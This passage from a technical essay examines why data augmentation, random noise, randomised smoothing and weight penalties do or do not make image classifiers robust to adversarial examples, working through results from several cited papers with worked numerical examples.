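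They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches at three resolutions. The estimated local dimension hardly changed between 64 × 64 and 320 × 320 pixels, but the networks became more vulnerable as the resolution rose. Tanay and Griffin found no such effect when they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. At both sizes, fooling a linear classifier on 99 per cent of the test digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel. Tanay and Griffin had added random noise to every pixel, so their data varied in every direction, which may explain the difference. The type of classifier could also explain it, and a ResNet-18 detects features of a different size relative to the image at each resolution.

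Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that ordinary attacks produce adversarial examples off the manifold, but that other adversarial examples lie on it. Robustness to those on the manifold was closely related to accuracy on new images, so more training data should help against them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for one synthetic data set that any model with even a small test error misclassifies points close to typical inputs. Removing weights on directions in which the training data do not vary would not affect such errors.

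Much of this evidence comes from simple data. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel note in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) that earlier studies by Tanay and Griffin, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, and Stutz and colleagues used synthetic data or small collections of images.

Adversarial training doesn't require knowing where the data manifold lies. Haldar and colleagues suggest that it works by giving the training data the full dimension of the input space, which requires many more examples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) offers a similar conjecture, that adversarial training stops the decision boundary from tilting along low-variance directions. Adversarial training still benefits from weight decay. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, removing weight decay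 from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered robust accuracy by about five percentage points.

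## What data augmentation can and cannot do

When the training data never vary in some direction, adding random noise to the inputs can have the same effect as weight decay. In linear regression with squared error, the two are equivalent. Nar and Sastry note that noise of variance s² on every coordinate of N training points adds Ns²‖w‖² to the average loss, which is the weight decay penalty λ‖w‖² with λ = Ns².

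The earlier linear classifier has the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and training points whose second coordinate is always zero. If an engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both coordinates and trains on half the mean squared error with a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w₂ by 1 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.999 on average. This is the same 0.1 per cent shrinkage per step as in the earlier weight decay example.

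Noise also improves the guarantee for two-layer networks in Theorem 1. Suppose the points that activate a hidden unit have an average squared component of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. The best possible guarantee is then a million times weaker than for data that vary equally in all directions. Noise of variance 0.01 raises the two values to 1.01 and 0.010001, which reduces the factor from a million to about 101, provided the noise rarely switches the unit off. The case against augmentation must therefore rest on how deeper networks behave.

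### Noise in a deep network

In a deep linear network, training sends every hidden signal to a single line, and the noisy copies end up on that line too. The noise still makes the network more robust. The whole network computes v·x for some vector v, and its average squared error on noisy copies of a point x with target y is

(v·x − y)² + s²‖v‖².

The second term penalises every component of v, including those that the original data leave undetermined. The hidden signals stay on their line, but the score becomes less steep in the directions an attacker could have used. This example is consistent with Nar and Sastry's cautious claim that extra points will fail to provide persistent excitation, but that claim does not imply the stronger one that augmentation can't improve robustness.

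Small noise has a similar effect on nonlinear networks of any depth. The score f changes by roughly the noise multiplied by the slope ∇f at the training point, so the average squared error rises by about s²‖∇f‖². Training with random noise therefore penalises the slope with respect to the input, which determines roughly how much a small perturbation can change the score.

Training with random noise penalizes the slope of the score only very weakly. An attacker who may move the image a Euclidean distance r can change the score by about r‖∇f‖. Noise of the same typical length r in d dimensions has a variance of only r²/d per coordinate, so it adds (r‖∇f‖)²/d to the loss. If the attacker can lower a score from its target of 1 to 0, the squared error on that perturbed image is 1. On a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, noise of the same length adds only 1/3,072, or about 0.0003, to the average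 loss. A penalty this small does little to remove the slope during training.

### Why random copies miss the worst case

The same weakness appears in the number of noisy copies that cross the decision boundary. The earlier factor of 55, by which an attacker outdoes typical random noise on a linear score, is roughly the square root of 3,072. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, bound the chance that a random copy crosses at all. If a flat boundary lies at distance ε from a point, and the copies fill a ball of radius δ around that point evenly, the share of copies on the wrong side is at most

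½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(d/2).

Sutton and colleagues compared random noise with attacks on small convolutional networks, each trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. For each image, they moved in a straight line along the gradient of the loss, up to a Euclidean distance of 5, and recorded the shortest change that altered the prediction. In the median of nine tasks, they found such a change for 90 per cent of the correctly classified test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. The table shows their results alongside the bound for a flat boundary.

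| Radius of the noise, relative to the attack | Bound on the share of copies that cross | Images that at least one of 2,000 copies changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.6% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 41% |

Random noise was far less effective than the attack, as the theory predicts, but far more effective than the bound allows. When the noise is ten times as long as the attack, the bound implies that 2,000 noisy copies should change the prediction for at most 0.02 per cent of images. The bound ignores the curvature of real networks' boundaries. The attack also searched only one direction, so the true distance to the boundary may be shorter than the recorded one. The comparison supports the general point about dimension, but not the extremely large numbers.

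The ImageNet images used here had 150,528 numbers each. Noise ten times as long as the attack changed one standard network's prediction for only 2.5 per cent of susceptible images, and another's for only 1.4 per cent.

A second model in the same paper suggests how far noise can push a boundary away from the data. Each class fills half of a ball of radius 1. The flat faces of the two halves are parallel, and the decision boundary runs midway between them. In high dimensions, almost all the points lie close to the flat faces. For noise of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives an upper limit on the share of noisy copies that cross the boundary. The limit is 21 per cent when the boundary is 0.01 from each face, and one in 20 million when it is 0.1 from each face.

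Noise therefore gives a strong training signal only while the boundary almost touches the data. Once the margin reaches a small fraction of the length of the noise, the noisy copies almost never reach the boundary. Correctly classified copies still contribute to the loss, but they provide hardly any information about where the boundary is.

Sutton and colleagues also trained networks with fresh random noise added to each image every time it appeared. The noise changed each pixel value, which ranges from 0 to 1, by a random amount between −a and a. The next table shows the networks' test results, averaged over the nine tasks.

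| Training noise a | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correctly classified images open to attack | Average length of successful attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

Even the heaviest noise, which makes an image almost unrecognisable, did not change the share of images open to attack, and it lowered accuracy by nine points. Noise with a = 0.1 has a typical length of 3.2, six times that of the average successful attack on the network trained with it. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.058 in any single direction, so almost no noisy copy moved as far in the direction of the attack as the attack itself did.

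These figures are weaker evidence about small budgets than they seem. An attack of length 5 is almost three times as long as the usual CIFAR-10 budget permits, so a network could become more robust within that budget without changing the third column. The last column is more informative, but the heavier noise also made the networks misclassify more images even without an attack, and the averages leave those images out. As Sutton and colleagues point out, these may be the images nearest the boundary, and omitting them would lengthen the average attack. The shorter attacks at a = 0.1 may mean that the network became more fragile, or only that the simple attack worked better on it.

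### How many copies would be enough

An engineer could place the copies deliberately instead of at random. If a linear classifier labels every copy of an image correctly, it also labels every weighted average of those copies correctly. The margin is therefore at least the radius of the largest ball around the image made up entirely of such averages.

With fewer than 3,073 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, the averages of the copies do not extend in every direction, so they guarantee no margin for a linear classifier. Two copies along each coordinate, shifted by r and −r, make 6,144 copies. Their averages fill a ball of radius r/55, which is the guaranteed margin. Nar and Sastry mention this arrangement as another way to reproduce the effect of weight decay in linear regression. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it would produce 307 million points. A nonlinear network gets no such guarantee,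 because it can classify every copy correctly and still misclassify points between them.

Moving the copies further out eventually gives some of them the wrong label. This happens when two training points with different labels lie closer together than the augmentation radius, so that some copies of one land near the other. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, use such a pair to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. A classifier that labels both points correctly has an adversarial example at each. A constant classifier has higher robust accuracy because, although it gets one point wrong, it is robust at the other.

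They propose giving each training point its own radius, equal to a fraction c of the distance to the nearest point with a different label. If c is at most one half, the regions around points with different labels never overlap. Suppose (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) to the other. With c = ½, the two points on the left get a radius of 0.1 and the two on the right get 0.55. If every point had a radius of 0.1, the horizontal boundary x₂ = 1 would be allowed, although it passes needlessly close to (1, 0.9). With the separate radii, the boundary has to rise to x₂ = 1.45 at x₁ = 1.

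Chowdhury and Urner prove that this method does not harm a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest training point. If the true labels are deterministic, the classifier's ordinary error still falls to zero as the number of original points grows. The theorem needs only one random copy per point, so the result evidently does not depend on covering every direction.

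The theorem concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it doesn't show that the copies produce robustness. The sample size it requires grows roughly as (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of dimensions and only a small share of the data lies within distance r of the ideal boundary. With ten dimensions and r = 0.3, this factor is 10¹⁵. The method fixes contradictory labels, but a random copy inside a well-chosen ball still misses the worst direction for the same reason as before.

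### Voting over noisy copies

Random noise becomes much more useful if the classifier also adds it at test time. Randomised smoothing does this by taking a majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the image. The network itself may remain fragile, but the vote shares change only gradually as an attacker alters the image, which makes certified robustness possible.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and a share p of all noisy copies, more than half, receives the leading label. An attacker who shifts the image shifts the whole cloud of copies. Among all regions that contain a share p of the cloud, the one that loses copies fastest is the region on one side of a flat boundary, with the attacker moving straight towards that boundary. In this worst case, the boundary lies at a distance of

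σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. No shorter perturbation can reduce the leading label's share to one half. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

Training on noisy copies matters here because a network trained without such noise may label the copies badly, leaving p too low for a useful certificate. Augmentation makes the network accurate under noise, and the vote turns that accuracy into protection against the worst perturbation. Neither the mathematics nor the method requires the hidden signals to be rich.

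Sutton and colleagues object that methods of this kind need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the input dimension, because random copies rarely change the label. This is true if the noise is only a few times as long as the adversarial perturbation. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 in 3,072 dimensions has a typical length of 13.9, which is 24 times the certified radius of 0.58. One copy in a hundred falls beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 0.58, whatever the dimension. If σ stays fixed for each pixel, the length of the noise grows with the dimension, and the number of samples needed no longer grows exponentially.

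The number of votes also limits the certificate. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9 per cent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to 0.95. Larger radii require more noise, which reduces accuracy. In the experiments above, noise with a = 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.29) lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost five points, even though the networks had only two classes to distinguish.

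The certificate is also weak in the maximum norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.58 covers every change of up to 2.7/255 per pixel value, about a third of the usual budget of 8/255.

### The product of two coordinates

Adversarial training avoids the weakness of random noise because it searches for the worst direction at each training image. Nar and Sastry argue that perturbing the inputs is still not enough in a deep network. In one experiment, they trained their four-layer network on images of horses and airplanes while perturbing only the inputs, by up to 0.02 in the maximum norm. The margins of the training images grew substantially, but those of the test images did not grow correspondingly. Perturbing the hidden layers as well brought the two sets of margins closer together.

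To explain the gap, they imagine that the first two input coordinates, x₁ and x₂, are zero in every training image and that a hidden unit computes their product. The unit then outputs zero throughout ordinary training, so the later layers' response to it never affects the loss. Changing each coordinate by up to 0.02 moves the product by at most 0.0004 (0.02 × 0.02), so even training on perturbed inputs has very little effect on how the later layers respond to this unit.

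Suppose the later layers multiply the unit's output by 1,000 and add the result to the score. Perturbing a training image by up to 0.02 then changes the product by at most 0.0004 and the score by at most 0.4, which may not be enough to alter the prediction. The same limits apply to a test image that also has x₁ = x₂ = 0 and is attacked with the same budget, so the unit makes this test image no more vulnerable than the training images.

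An attack can exploit the unit at an image with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0. Before the attack, the product is zero and the network may classify the image correctly. Raising both coordinates by 0.02 makes the product 0.52 × 0.02 = 0.0104 and changes the score by 10.4. This is an adversarial example, but it requires a test image with a feature that is absent from all the training images. Nar and Sastry apply their argument to points that are not close to the training data, and it makes sense for unfamiliar kinds of input. It is much less convincing for the test images of CIFAR-10, which come from the same collection as the training images.

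The example also gives a reason to collect more data. If images with x₁ = 0.5 sometimes occur, a larger training set will eventually contain some. A perturbation of 0.02 at such an image moves the product by 0.0104, 26 times as far as before, so training can correct the later layers. Copies of the old images would not allow this correction, because x₁ stays close to zero in all of them.

### New images and altered copies

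A gap between the margins of training and test points can also arise in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. In one example, each data point has 3,072 coordinates, and each coordinate averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The coordinates vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of 5. The classifier labels x by the sign of w·x, where w is the average of all the training points, with the signs of the negative-class points reversed. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5, half the distance from a class average to zero.

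The table shows approximately what happens as the number of independent training points grows. The margins are in the maximum norm. For the test points, the table gives the margin at the average score.

| Training points | Accuracy on unaltered test points | Robust accuracy | Margin of a training point | Margin of a test point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 6.4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% | 2.3 | 0.66 |
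| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.2 | 0.99 |

Trained on one point, the classifier is accurate on unaltered data and extremely robust at that point, yet an attacker can fool it on almost every test point. The weights contain 3,072 small estimation errors, whose effects mostly cancel in an unaltered test point, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Adding new points to the training set reduces these errors by averaging them out.

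Adding altered copies of the training point does not improve robust accuracy. If an engineer makes a million noisy copies of the single training point, their average is almost exactly that point, so w barely changes and robust accuracy stays near 1 per cent. The copies contain no information about the class averages that the original point lacked, so ten independent points improve robust accuracy more than any number of copies of one point.

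This model is open to Nar and Sastry's objection to Schmidt and colleagues, that a linear classifier leaves out the low-dimensional signals of deeper networks. But a deep linear network has those signals and can still benefit from more data. Under cross-entropy, it tends towards the maximum-margin boundary. With one training point, that boundary is exactly the same as that of the classifier in the table. With ten, the two are close, because ten such points in 3,072 dimensions all become support vectors with similar influence. Every hidden layer collapses to a line, but robust accuracy still rises from about 1 to about 93 per cent as the training set grows.

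This answers the reply in principle, but not for networks that classify photographs. In the model, the direction that best separates the unaltered data is also robust, so ordinary training finds it given enough points. With photographs, the goal of classifying accurately may leave many directions undetermined, or using fragile directions may improve accuracy. More unaltered images of the same kind might not change that.

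Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They conclude that on other data sets and models, too, a network needs more samples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, and that the number grows with the input dimension. The number also depends on the type of data. A mixture of Gaussian distributions, like the model above, requires more samples than a mixture of Bernoulli distributions, in which every coordinate takes one of two values.

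Xiong and colleagues add that most of the theory rests on simple artificial distributions like these, and that most of the experiments use only images. The survey therefore supports the direction of the effect, but it can't be used to estimate how many photographs would be enough.

### Extra data in adversarial training

Data augmentation and adversarial training solve different problems, so it matters whether an engineer adds new images to ordinary or to adversarial training. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbations of the images the network already has, but it provides no information about what other images look like. New images provide that information, but unless someone perturbs them, they contain no direct information about how the network should treat an attacked image. One would therefore expect new images to help most when the network trains on perturbed versions of them.

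In Nar and Sastry's experiment with perturbed inputs, the training margins grew and the test margins did not, as one would expect from the table above for a small training set. Their two classes contain only 10,000 training images, and they did not vary that number, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap between training and test margins came from poorly excited hidden layers or from too few images. Repeating it with a quarter or half of the images would help to separate the two explanations, since the gap should shrink steadily as images are added only if too few images caused it.

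An engineer with few real images can use a generative model to produce more, and Xiong and colleagues list generated data among the practical ways to improve robustness. Generated images are more than altered copies, but they aren't equivalent to new observations. Suppose someone fits a generator to the ten points in the model above by estimating the class averages, then draws a million new points from it. The new points have the same average as the original ten, so the classifier gains nothing.

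A generator can add information only if it draws on knowledge from outside the original training set. It may have trained on other images, or its design may build in correct assumptions about images, such as that moving an object across the picture doesn't change what the object is. Xiong and colleagues report that mislabelled samples reduce robust accuracy, so the generated images also need correct labels. A gain from generated images would still be evidence against the view that more data cannot help, because it would show that a larger training set can make the same deep network more robust.

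## Penalties on the size of the weights

In linear regression, adding random noise to the training points is equivalent to weight decay. Theorem 6 of Nar and Sastry extends this equivalence to other weight penalties by replacing the noise with the two most extreme perturbations of each training point.

### Two extreme perturbations

Suppose a linear model predicts w·x for a training point x with target y, and let r = y − w·x be its error. A perturbation of size ε can change the prediction by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w if ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights if ε limits the change in each coordinate.

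The two extreme perturbations therefore produce errors of r + ε‖w‖ and r − ε‖w‖. When we average their squares, the terms containing r‖w‖ cancel:

½(r + ε‖w‖)² + ½(r − ε‖w‖)² = r² + ε²‖w‖².

Training on both perturbed copies is thus the same as training on the original point with a penalty of ε²‖w‖². For N points, the penalty is Nε²‖w‖². For example, if w = (3, 4), the original error r is 0.5 and the Euclidean budget is 0.1, the errors on the two copies are 1 and 0. Their mean square is 0.5, which is the sum of 0.25 from the original error and 0.25 from the penalty. If the budget of 0.1 applied to each coordinate instead, ‖w‖ would be 7 and the penalty 0.49.

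Theorem 6 also allows other powers of the norm, such as λ‖w‖ instead of λ‖w‖². This is because minimising an error plus a penalty gives the best fit among all weights up to a certain size, and a limit on ‖w‖² is also a limit on ‖w‖. But with these other powers, the relation between λ and ε depends on the trained weights, so an engineer cannot convert one into the other before training. For the first power, the relation is λ = 2Nε²‖w‖.

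The theorem needs an exception for the first power. With a single training point x = 1 and target y = 1, the penalty 2|w| makes w = 0 the best solution. Training on the two perturbed copies instead gives w = 1/(1 + ε²), which is positive for every finite ε. The exception matters little in practice, because it arises only when the penalty is strong enough to remove the model's dependence on the input altogether.

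### What adversarial training adds

Adversarial training keeps only the worse of the two perturbations. With squared error, its loss at one point is

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

The middle term depends on the error as well as the weights, so no penalty computed from the weights alone can reproduce it. It penalizes the weights most at points the model fits badly and is zero at points the model fits exactly.

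The difference can change the solution. When the only training point is again x = 1, y = 1, and ε = 0.5, training on both extremes gives w = 0.8, whereas adversarial training gives w = 1, which fits the point exactly. An attacker can cause an error of up to 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

This example counts against one of Nar and Sastry's objections to adversarial training. They argue that adversarial training treats the loss as the ultimate goal, although the loss is only a proxy for the task, whereas their two-sided version keeps predictions close to the target throughout the neighbourhood of each training point. But squared error measures distance from the target, so adversarial training with that loss minimises the largest distance in each neighbourhood. The objection is stronger for cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the correct class's score rises.

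### Cross-entropy and the direction of the weights

Nar and Sastry show that the equivalence between penalties and extra data fails for cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier with the score wx has a positive training point at 1 and a negative one at −1, and we replace each point with two copies, one moved 0.5 to the left and one moved 0.5 to the right. The classes remain separable, so the average loss keeps falling as w grows. It is about 0.34 when w = 1 and 0.0034 when w = 10. A penalty would stop w from growing indefinitely, so it cannot be equivalent to training on the perturbed copies.

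But the boundary lies at zero whether w is 1 or 10, so a penalty has to lead to the right direction for the weight vector, as a weak penalty does in a linear model.

To see why, fix the size of the weights at R and compare two directions, one with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.9. The lowest score among the training points is R for the first and 0.9R for the second. Once the scores are large, each point's loss is close to e^(−score), so the total loss over N points is at most about Ne^(−R) for the larger margin and at least about e^(−0.9R) for the smaller one. With 50,000 points, the larger margin gives the lower loss whenever R exceeds about 110. The penalty depends only on R, so it is the same for both directions. Weakening the penalty lets R grow, and in the limit only a maximum-margin direction minimizes the loss plus the penalty.

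The penalty also determines which margin the classifier maximises. Penalising the Euclidean length of w maximises the Euclidean margin, and penalising the sum of the absolute weights maximises the margin in the maximum norm. Gradient descent without a penalty tends to maximise the Euclidean margin, so an explicit penalty on the absolute weights can work better if the attacker's perturbation is limited in the maximum norm.

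A suitable penalty raises the margin from 0.196 to 1 in the earlier cross-entropy example with the training points (11, 1) and (9, 1). Suppose the engineer penalises w₁² + w₂² but leaves the offset b free. The second coordinate is always 1, so replacing w₂ with zero and b with b + w₂ leaves both scores unchanged and reduces the penalty. The best solution therefore has w₂ = 0, and by symmetry its boundary lies at x₁ = 10, with a margin of 1. This holds for any strength of penalty that leaves w₁ above zero. If the engineer penalised b too, the margin would approach 0.196 as the penalty weakened.

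So a data-independent penalty restores the best possible margin in a case where Nar and Sastry considered a poor one unavoidable.

Adding a penalty of ε‖w‖ to the ordinary loss also gives an upper bound on the loss under attack, though the two are not equivalent. The bound holds because lowering a score by ε‖w‖ raises the cross-entropy loss by at most ε‖w‖. When ε‖w‖ = 2, a point on the boundary has a loss under attack of 2.13 and a bound of 2.69. A point with a score of 10 has a loss under attack of 0.0003, but its bound is about 2. Minimising the bound therefore shrinks the weights even when every point is already safe, which can reduce accuracy.

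### Support vector machines

For a support vector machine, an exact equivalence holds against a different kind of attacker. The usual loss for these classifiers is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the score for the correct class. Suppose the attacker may move all the training points, but the lengths of the moves may add up to no more than C. Each unit of movement lowers a score by at most ‖w‖, and so raises the total loss by at most ‖w‖. The attacker achieves this maximum by spending the whole budget on one point whose score is already 1 or less. The worst-case loss is then exactly

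Σ max(0, 1 − sᵢ) + C‖w‖,

which is the ordinary loss plus a weight penalty. If the classes are not separable, there is always such a point, because the classifier gets at least one wrong.

An attacker with a budget of ε for each of N points is weaker than one who can divide a total budget of C = Nε among them freely. Suppose 5 of 100 points have scores below 1 and the other 95 have scores too high for the attack to increase their loss. The first attacker adds 5ε‖w‖ to the total loss, while the second adds 100ε‖w‖. A weight penalty can thus protect a linear classifier against input perturbations, although it may be stronger than necessary.

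### Small weights in a nonlinear network

In a nonlinear network, the smallest weights that fit the data may produce a function that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for two-layer ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, on data for which robust networks also exist.

They start from a known result about gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If training reaches a point where the network classifies every training point correctly with a small enough loss, the weights grow without limit and their proportions approach a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem

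minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to a score of at least 1 for the correct class at every training point,

where θ contains all the weights and offsets. First-order conditions require the slopes to balance, as they do at a minimum. They do not guarantee that the solution is a minimum, so training may end at a network whose weights are not the smallest possible.

The training loss in this result has no penalty. Adding a very weak weight decay penalty would not change the target, because the argument above about the size and direction of the weights also applies to these networks. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best network is the one with the smallest weights that achieve the required scores, and it also satisfies the first-order conditions.

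An example from Vardi and colleagues shows how small weights and robustness can conflict. It has 100 training points in 100 dimensions, with half the points in each class. Point i has the value 10 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The following table compares three networks that give every point a score of exactly 1 or −1. The first two come from the example, and the third has a single hidden unit for each class. To make the comparison fair, the weights into and out of each unit have been scaled to the same size, which doesn't change the function the network computes.

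| Network | Sum of squared weights and offsets | Euclidean distance an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per point, with negative offsets | 204 | 5 |
| One unit per point, without offsets | 20 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, without offsets | 2.8 | 1 |

The most robust network has by far the largest weights. Its negative offsets keep each unit inactive except near its own training point, so an attacker must move far before another unit responds. Without the offsets, every other unit is exactly at its threshold. A small step towards all 50 points of the opposite class then activates 50 units, and their small contributions add up. The network with one unit per class uses its weights most efficiently, because a single weight vector serves 50 points, but it is also the easiest to attack.

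Leaving the offsets out of the penalty solved the problem for the linear classifier. Here it only lowers the figure for the robust network from 204 to 40, which is still about 14 times the figure for the network with one unit per class.

### From the example to a theorem

Vardi and colleagues' theorem covers training points of length √d in d dimensions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share in each class. For m such points, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the prediction at every one. If the points are almost exactly perpendicular, m can be proportional to d, and the required length stays constant as d grows. Changing the predictions of a robust network on the same data takes perturbations of length proportional to √d.

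The attack uses one direction for the whole data set, the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones. Under the first-order conditions, each hidden unit's weight vector is a combination of training points. Because these points are nearly perpendicular, moving a positive point against the attack direction lowers the input to every unit that supports the positive class and raises the input to every unit that supports the negative class. Some of the units that support the negative class may be inactive at first. The first part of the move brings them to their thresholds, and the rest activates them, which lowers the score.

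This weakness differs from the one that idle weights cause, because the attack direction here is a combination of training points. A weight vector made up of training points has no component in a direction where the data never vary, so an attacker gains nothing by moving that way. Weight decay can thus remove the idle weights and still favour a network that is fragile along directions in which the data vary. This may help explain why smaller initial weights hardly improved Melamed and colleagues' MNIST network against attacks within the 32 dimensions of its data.

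The proof limits the number of training points to a multiple of the number of dimensions, d, if the points are perpendicular, and to only about √d/log d if they are random. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on up to d^1.5 points, which is about 32,000 for 1,000 dimensions. At least 92 per cent of the points ended up with scores close to the lowest one, and a single small perturbation could change the predictions for all of these points. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units needed almost the same perturbation.

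However, Vardi and colleagues drew the labels at random, so there was no pattern to learn and the networks had to memorise the points. They also trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond where ordinary training stops. The experiments therefore show that the theorem's conclusion can hold for datasets larger than the theorem allows, but they are weak evidence about classifiers that generalise to new images.

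### More data with the same fragility

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) addresses both gaps by studying data with a learnable pattern and attacking test points instead of training points. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √d, and each cluster has a single label. The paper proves that any two-layer ReLU network satisfying the same first-order conditions classifies new points accurately but is fragile. If each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the prediction at almost every test point.

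A robust network also exists for these data. It has one hidden unit per cluster, each with a negative offset, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √d/8 to fool it. Near a typical point only one unit is active, so the network responds only to movement along that cluster's direction, whereas the trained networks respond to movement along all k directions at once.

This result holds for a wide range of training set sizes, so it bears directly on whether extra data helps. For example, suppose d = 3,072, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, and there are nine very tight clusters whose centres are exactly perpendicular. With 90 per cent probability, the theorem covers any training set from about 580 to about a million points, and the first-order conditions lead to the same weakness throughout that range. In the earlier linear example, extra points helped because they reduced errors in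 the estimated class averages. Here even exact knowledge of the cluster centres would not help, because the fragility comes from how the network combines them.

The data contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues point out that for tight clusters, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same points is accurate, and it takes a perturbation of order √d to change its predictions. More data therefore fail to help for a different reason from Nar and Sastry's, because this network has only one hidden layer and its inputs vary along every cluster direction.

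Nine is also the largest number of clusters that the assumptions allow in this example. The factor √k is therefore at most 3, and because the theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, it does not establish severe fragility for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With wider clusters, which have a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, the assumptions fail at this dimension even for two clusters. The theorem is most informative about how fragility grows with the dimension and the number of clusters.

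Weight decay helped in the earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it would also be wrong to conclude that it makes ordinary image classifiers less robust. The theorems compare networks that fit the training data exactly. A stronger penalty can stop a network from fitting noise, and can shrink unused weights long before training reaches the limit the theorems describe.

### Changing the activation function

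Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the tendency towards small weights but change the function that each hidden unit computes. For inputs of length 1, they multiply the output of each ReLU unit by cos^(p−1)(θ), where θ is the angle between the input and the unit's weight vector. With p = 1 the unit is an ordinary ReLU, but with p = 3 it responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights.

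They study K clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, grouped into two classes. One classifier has hidden units that point towards the average of each class, and the other has units that point towards the individual cluster centres. Both are accurate on unaltered data if the clusters are tight enough. The critical attack length for the classifier with class averages is 1/√K, which is 0.1 with 100 clusters. For the classifier with individual centres, it is √2/2, or about 0.71, if p is at least 2. No classifier could do better than 0.71 at every centre, because centres of opposite classes are only √2 apart.

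Pointing the units at individual centres is not enough with an ordinary ReLU (p = 1). Suppose an attacker moves a positive centre by 0.1, equally towards 50 negative centres. Each of the 50 units receives an input of 0.014, and their combined output is about 0.71, close to the score of 1 that the attacker has to overcome. With p = 3, each output is roughly the cube of 0.014, so the total is only about 0.00014.

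The change also reverses which arrangement has smaller weights. Suppose a class has 50 clusters and the network must give each centre a score of 1. The table shows the smallest sum of squared weights for that class.

| Activation | One unit for the class average | One unit per cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 14 | 100 |
| p = 3 | 707 | 100 |

The cosine between the class average and each centre is 1/√50. With p = 3, the output contains the cube of this small number, so a single unit needs very large weights to cover the whole class. With p = 2, the two arrangements incur the same penalty. A penalty on the squared weights can therefore favour either the fragile classifier or the robust one, depending on the activation function. This weakens the case against data-independent regularisers in general, because the same formula works well for some networks and badly for others.

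Min and Vidal conjecture that gradient descent from very small random weights finds the class averages when p = 1 and the individual centres when p is 3 or somewhat higher. They prove part of this for an early phase of training on the exact centres, while the weights are still small. In this phase, each unit turns towards a weighted mixture of the training points that activate it. With p = 1, these points count equally, which pulls the unit towards the class average. With a higher p, points close to the unit's current direction count more, so it tends to settle on one cluster.

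In a simulation with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, networks with 2,000 hidden units behaved as the conjecture predicts, and the network with p = 3 was much more robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that, in a related setting, gradient descent makes each hidden unit's weight vector a weighted average of useful features. It argues that this averaging is a key factor in the fragility of deep networks, although the proof concerns a particularly simple form of averaging.

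The experiments with real images are encouraging but limited. Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units to say whether an MNIST digit was even or odd, so that each digit formed a natural subclass. Robustness to attacks in the maximum norm rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than with an ordinary ReLU. The advantage remained when the networks had to identify the digits themselves. It also appeared when they trained a two-layer classifier on features that a large pretrained network extracted from photographs of objects.

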